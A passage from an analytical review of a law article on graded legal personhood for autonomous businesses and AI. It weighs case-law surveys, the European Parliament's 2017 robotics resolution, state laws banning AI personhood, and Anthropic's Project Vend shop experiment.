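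Reyes also seems to apply the real entity theory unevenly. A Distributed Business Entity counts as real partly because its software could keep the venture going without incorporation. The same was true of Metronome, yet she treats an Autonomous Entity's software before incorporation as mere property. She could sensibly distinguish the two by saying that a Distributed Business Entity already has a group of people behind it, but that argument relies on the aggregate theory again, and the real entity theory adds little to it.

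### Should software have legal personhood at all?

Some scholars would reject the first step of this argument. Reyes cites Banteka, a legal scholar who examined 53 American court decisions on whether various artificial entities were legal persons. The courts relied on 32 considerations, most commonly whether a statute conferred personhood (47 percent of cases) and whether the entity could sue and be sued (40 percent). Autonomy, which writers on AI often emphasize, came up in 2 percent. Banteka concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI and that legislators should be very cautious about granting it.

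This is strong evidence against the idea that software could gain legal personhood in court just by growing more capable. It is weaker evidence against Reyes's proposal, because her businesses would get their status from a corporation statute, the kind of basis courts most often look for. Some of the courts also asked whether an entity was made up of individuals. That counts against personhood for Autonomous Entities, but it fits her decision to rank them lowest.

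The case law may change from what Banteka found. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) thinks that existing legal authority on the rights of business corporations could support a plausible argument for AI personhood, because law develops by analogy. If so, litigants could use a legislature's grant of limited personhood to argue for more.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, whom Reyes also cites, argue that people would use artificial persons to avoid liability, and that an artificial person with no money cannot compensate anyone. Their example is the International Tin Council, an organization of governments that ran up debts and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not collect from the council, and the English courts would not make the member governments pay. Courts rarely hold a company's owners liable for its obligations, and an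 autonomous business may have no owner.

This objection seems to merit more weight than the article gives it, since the consumer with a $2 million injury and a defendant that has only $50,000 is in much the same position as the tin creditors. Reyes has a partial answer, because Bryson and colleagues accept that the law can grant rights and duties separately. A legislature could therefore make an Autonomous Entity answerable in court without giving it much else, though somebody would still have to provide enough money to cover claims against it.

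### What the European Parliament did

In describing the hybrid social person, Reyes incorrectly writes that the European Parliament "created a class of 'electronic persons'". In a resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) only asked the European Commission to consider six possible legal solutions, the last of which was a special legal status "in the long run" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The resolution also states that, for the time being, "responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

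A news story that Reyes cites for the Parliament's reasoning does not support the claim either. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* reported in January 2017 that a committee had backed a draft and that the full Parliament had yet to vote. The abstract of Reyes's article is more accurate, since it mentions only that the European Union has considered the question. Correcting the mistake does not undo the argument for limited personhood, but it removes an apparent legislative precedent.

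The other options on the list are more useful for the injured consumer. The European Parliament suggested requiring a robot's producer or owner to buy insurance, and setting up a compensation fund for damage that insurance did not cover. A compulsory $2 million policy could pay for the whole injury in the widget example, whether or not the business was a legal person. The Parliament also raised the possibility of collecting contributions to a fund through a one-off fee when a robot goes on the market. That would suit a business whose founders plan to leave, because they would have to pay before they left.

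## What did the article ask of lawmakers, and how have they and other scholars responded?

Reyes advises lawmakers against looking for one answer that covers everything, whereas one option before the European Parliament was a single new status for the most sophisticated robots. Her article ends with three lessons for people who write laws about AI systems. Some people were already writing such laws, and she points to a 2018 act in Malta that gave autonomous businesses a path to legal personality and a model law for DAOs that the Coalition of Automated Legal Applications, a civil society group, proposed in 2019.

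Her first lesson is that no single theory of personhood fits every case. She thinks earlier writers assumed that an autonomous business would get the usual corporate personhood once it became a corporation. She warns that generalizing like this can lead lawyers to dismiss a real change, as they did with Personless Corporation, or to write rules that burden businesses needlessly. But a judge allowed to use several theories could pick whichever one supports the result they want, and scholars already complain that the Supreme Court jumps between theories of the corporation. Reyes tries to prevent this by tying each theory to facts about the business, though how well this works depends on how well the theories and facts are matched.

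The second lesson concerns *technology neutrality*, the principle that law should not favor one technology over another. A 1996 United Nations model law, for example, aimed to treat users of electronic documents the same as users of paper. Reyes accepts the principle but thinks lawyers often use it as an excuse not to learn how a technology works. In her version, a law describes an activity by its function and does not name the technology. Equal treatment may then require different wording for different technologies.

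To take an example that isn't hers, suppose a state wants someone to be responsible for the accuracy of a business's accounts, so it requires a director to sign them. A DAO has no directors, so this rule would either exempt it or be impossible for it to follow. The state could get an equivalent result by requiring any business without a board to appoint an outside auditor. Lawmakers would need to know how a DAO works to write that rule, even though it doesn't mention blockchains.

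Reyes's third lesson is that how people use a technology matters for legal analysis, but its level of automation does not. This seems to conflict with an earlier passage in the article, where she says a corporation's constitutional rights should depend on "the degree of autonomy" it enjoys. The two statements are compatible if autonomy means freedom from human control and automation means the amount of work software does. Dash is heavily automated, but its autonomy in this sense is modest because its masternode owners still vote on spending.

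In practice, it is hard to separate the level of automation from who makes the decisions. If Dash's owners replaced their votes with an algorithm that chose the projects, the network would move toward the Autonomous Entity group, which has the fewest rights. The automation would matter because it took a decision away from people. A law based on the third lesson should probably depend on who makes which decisions, with the level of automation used only as evidence.

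### Rights as a reward for flatter governance

Reyes also thinks the spectrum could help reform ordinary companies. If businesses whose owners take part in management had fuller rights, a legislature could offer those rights to any corporation that changed its governance to match. She adds that the contrast might give lawmakers a chance to cut back the rights of companies that kept the usual structure.

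She leaves open in her conclusion whether lawmakers could adopt such a scheme and whether it would survive a challenge under the Supreme Court's decisions on corporate personhood. Her doubt seems justified, because corporations get their rights partly from statutes and partly from the Court's reading of the Constitution, and a legislature controls only the statutes. It could not reward a company whose shareholders vote more often with more First Amendment protection. If it tried to bar companies with powerful boards from political speech, those companies could rely on *Citizens United*.

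Lawmakers have more room to limit rights that come from statutes. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed Hobby Lobby, a family-owned chain of craft stores, to refuse on religious grounds to cover certain contraceptives in its health plan. The Court relied on a federal statute, so Congress could in principle reserve that protection for companies whose owners actually run them.

The rights offered in return would also have to be valuable enough for directors to give up much of their power, and Reyes doesn't specify what those rights would be. A company might introduce shareholder votes that few people use, so the legislature would need a way to test whether shareholders actually participate.

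### How other scholars have used the article

Later scholars cite the article but seem rarely to engage with its taxonomy or its spectrum in detail. Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2024) cites it in two introductory footnotes. One lists it with two other works that directly discuss AI personhood, and the other includes it in a longer list that also mentions Reyes's 2022 blog post. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) lists it among nine overviews of the debate and cites the pages where Reyes surveys the AI literature. These footnotes acknowledge the article as part of the field without applying its categories or disputing its grades.

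Rhee's own proposal divides businesses differently, allowing AI to manage private, noncorporate firms but not corporations. Rhee considers whether a future AI with self-awareness, agency and general intelligence could be a legal person in its own right and manage a firm, where today AI can only be the firm's property. Rhee expects that such an AI would create more value as a manager than as a tool, but would exclude it from managing corporations because they are too important and can do more harm to outsiders.

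So Rhee would base what is allowed on the business's legal form, while Reyes looks at its ties to people. Rhee's rule is easier for a court to apply, but it lets AI managers use the LLC, the form that Bayern's zero-member technique relies on. Rhee would also require federal registration and reporting, capital requirements linked to limited liability, and rules for removing AI managers. A capital requirement would help the consumer with a $2 million injury more than limited personhood alone, because it affects how much money the business has when she sues.

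A separate line of work, which is not a reply to Reyes, questions whether corporate personhood is the right model for AI at all. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish "fictional" persons, such as corporations, which the law creates, from "non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, whom the law recognizes. They warn against treating corporate personhood as a first step toward the human kind, and raise three main problems with using it for advanced AI:

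- *Non-identity*: a company is a legal arrangement and an AI is a physical system, so creating a company does not turn the AI into a person. They compare this to a grandfather who owns an art supply business. A court can dissolve the business, but not him.
- *Derogability*: the state can revise or remove a corporation's rights, while some human rights, such as freedom from slavery, are supposed to be inalienable.
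- *Wrong rights*: corporations lack some rights that an AI might need if people came to treat it as a companion or an equal, such as a right to liberty.

These are good objections to using corporate personhood to bring robots into the human community, but Reyes does not propose that. All three of her grades apply to corporations, and the state's power to take away a corporation's rights is useful for her purposes. Alexander and colleagues accept that non-identity might not matter if the aim were mainly to provide a suitable defendant for injury claims, which is close to Reyes's aim for Autonomous Entities. They also think the law should keep treating the AI systems of 2025 as objects.

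The non-identity problem exposes some loose language in Reyes's article. She writes that an AI system within the corporate form may be property, a conduit for human activity, or "the corporation itself". Taken literally, the last description confuses the program with the legal entity it runs. The distinction between the two became more important when states began to legislate against AI personhood.

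### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots. The text, which Blomquist, Long and Gladd reproduce in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The law predates ChatGPT, and AI was not its main target.

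Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids any governmental entity from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, animals or the environment. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025) notes that the list extends to plants, weather and atmospheric gases. Representative Walt Brooks, the sponsor, told a committee that the bill identified personhood as "a human being, and that's it", but corporations kept their legal personhood.

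By September 2026, lawmakers in 12 states had introduced bills of this kind, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes them. It lists four states with bans in force (Idaho, Utah, Tennessee and North Dakota), but North Dakota probably does not belong on the list. Liebman explains that the original 2023 bill would have denied personhood to AI and corporations, but legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. The enacted law only defines "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

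Newer bills address AI directly and in more detail. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declare AI systems to be "non-sentient entities" that may not, among other things, marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for a harm. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has invoked the religious doctrine that only humans are made in God's image.

AI Frontiers expects the enacted laws to have little immediate effect, because AI systems have no legal rights to lose. The laws mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood in future cases. Banteka's survey of court decisions suggests that judges were not eager to do so.

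The Idaho and Utah laws conflict with Reyes's case-by-case method as well as her likely conclusions, because they deny personhood to all AI in all settings. Whether they rule out even her lowest grade of personhood depends on what personhood means. Liebman describes two leading theories. On the *orthodox theory*, anything that holds legal rights or duties is a legal person, so making a program answerable in court would give it the status that Idaho forbids. On the *bundle theory*, personhood is a cluster of many rights and duties, and something can hold a few of them without being a person, so a state could impose particular duties on a program and still deny that it was a person.

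### Do the bans reach a company run by software?

Laws that deny personhood to computer programs probably do not prevent software from running a company in most cases. In Bayern's arrangement, the LLC holds all the rights and the program needs none, so the company keeps its rights even if the program is denied personhood. AI Frontiers similarly observes that the bans do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation.

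Idaho's law has an exception that preserves the status of any corporation or other business entity that the state's laws recognized "prior to July 1, 2022". This could cover the kinds of entity that existed before that date, including every future LLC, or only the particular companies that already existed. Under the second reading, a company formed in 2023 would fall outside the exception, but this would matter only if a court considered the company itself to be artificial intelligence.

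Someone challenging an ownerless company in Idaho could make that argument, and Reyes's phrase about AI as "the corporation itself" would support it. The better answer is that the company and the program are separate, because the state could dissolve the company while the program kept running, or the company could replace the program and keep its property. Still, the law is uncertain enough that Linda Halsey, in a 2024 article that Liebman summarizes, urges Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood. Halsey argues that the ban conflicts with the corporate personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI.

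The proposed bans on holding corporate office would more closely match how such companies work. They would presumably stop a corporation from appointing a program as its chief executive or a director, but they might not cover an LLC that has no officers and follows a program's instructions.

The bans also illustrate Reyes's warning about laws that name a technology. Idaho's section does not define artificial intelligence. A smart contract that releases money after a vote is ordinary code, and a court might well decide that it is not AI, although a language model that chose how to spend the same money would be. If the worry is a company that nobody can control, a better legal test would be whether some identifiable person can stop its payments, whatever software it uses.

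### Programs that need no human upkeep

Reyes doubted in 2021 that Algorithmic Entities would soon spread. AI agents have since made it easier to automate a business's decisions as well as its maintenance, but handing a business to an agent does not by itself remove the people involved in it.

Anthropic's Project Vend experiment is an early example. In 2025 the company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Staff from Andon Labs, which helped run the test, restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude could not legally own the goods or the takings, so they belonged to the people and companies behind the experiment. Those people could also change Claude's instructions or end the test, but LoPucki's definition of an Algorithmic Entity rules out such control.

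Reyes's doubt was about whether humans would need to modify the program, but that definition depends on whether they can. Software that repairs itself could remove the need while still leaving humans able to modify it. If a business rents its AI, the developer can also alter or withdraw the model. To create an Algorithmic Entity, a founder would have to give up control deliberately and make sure that no supplier kept it. In September 2026, AI Frontiers still said it "might be possible" to set up a corporation run by AI agents, and suggested that trying could provide evidence about how such agents respond to legal incentives.
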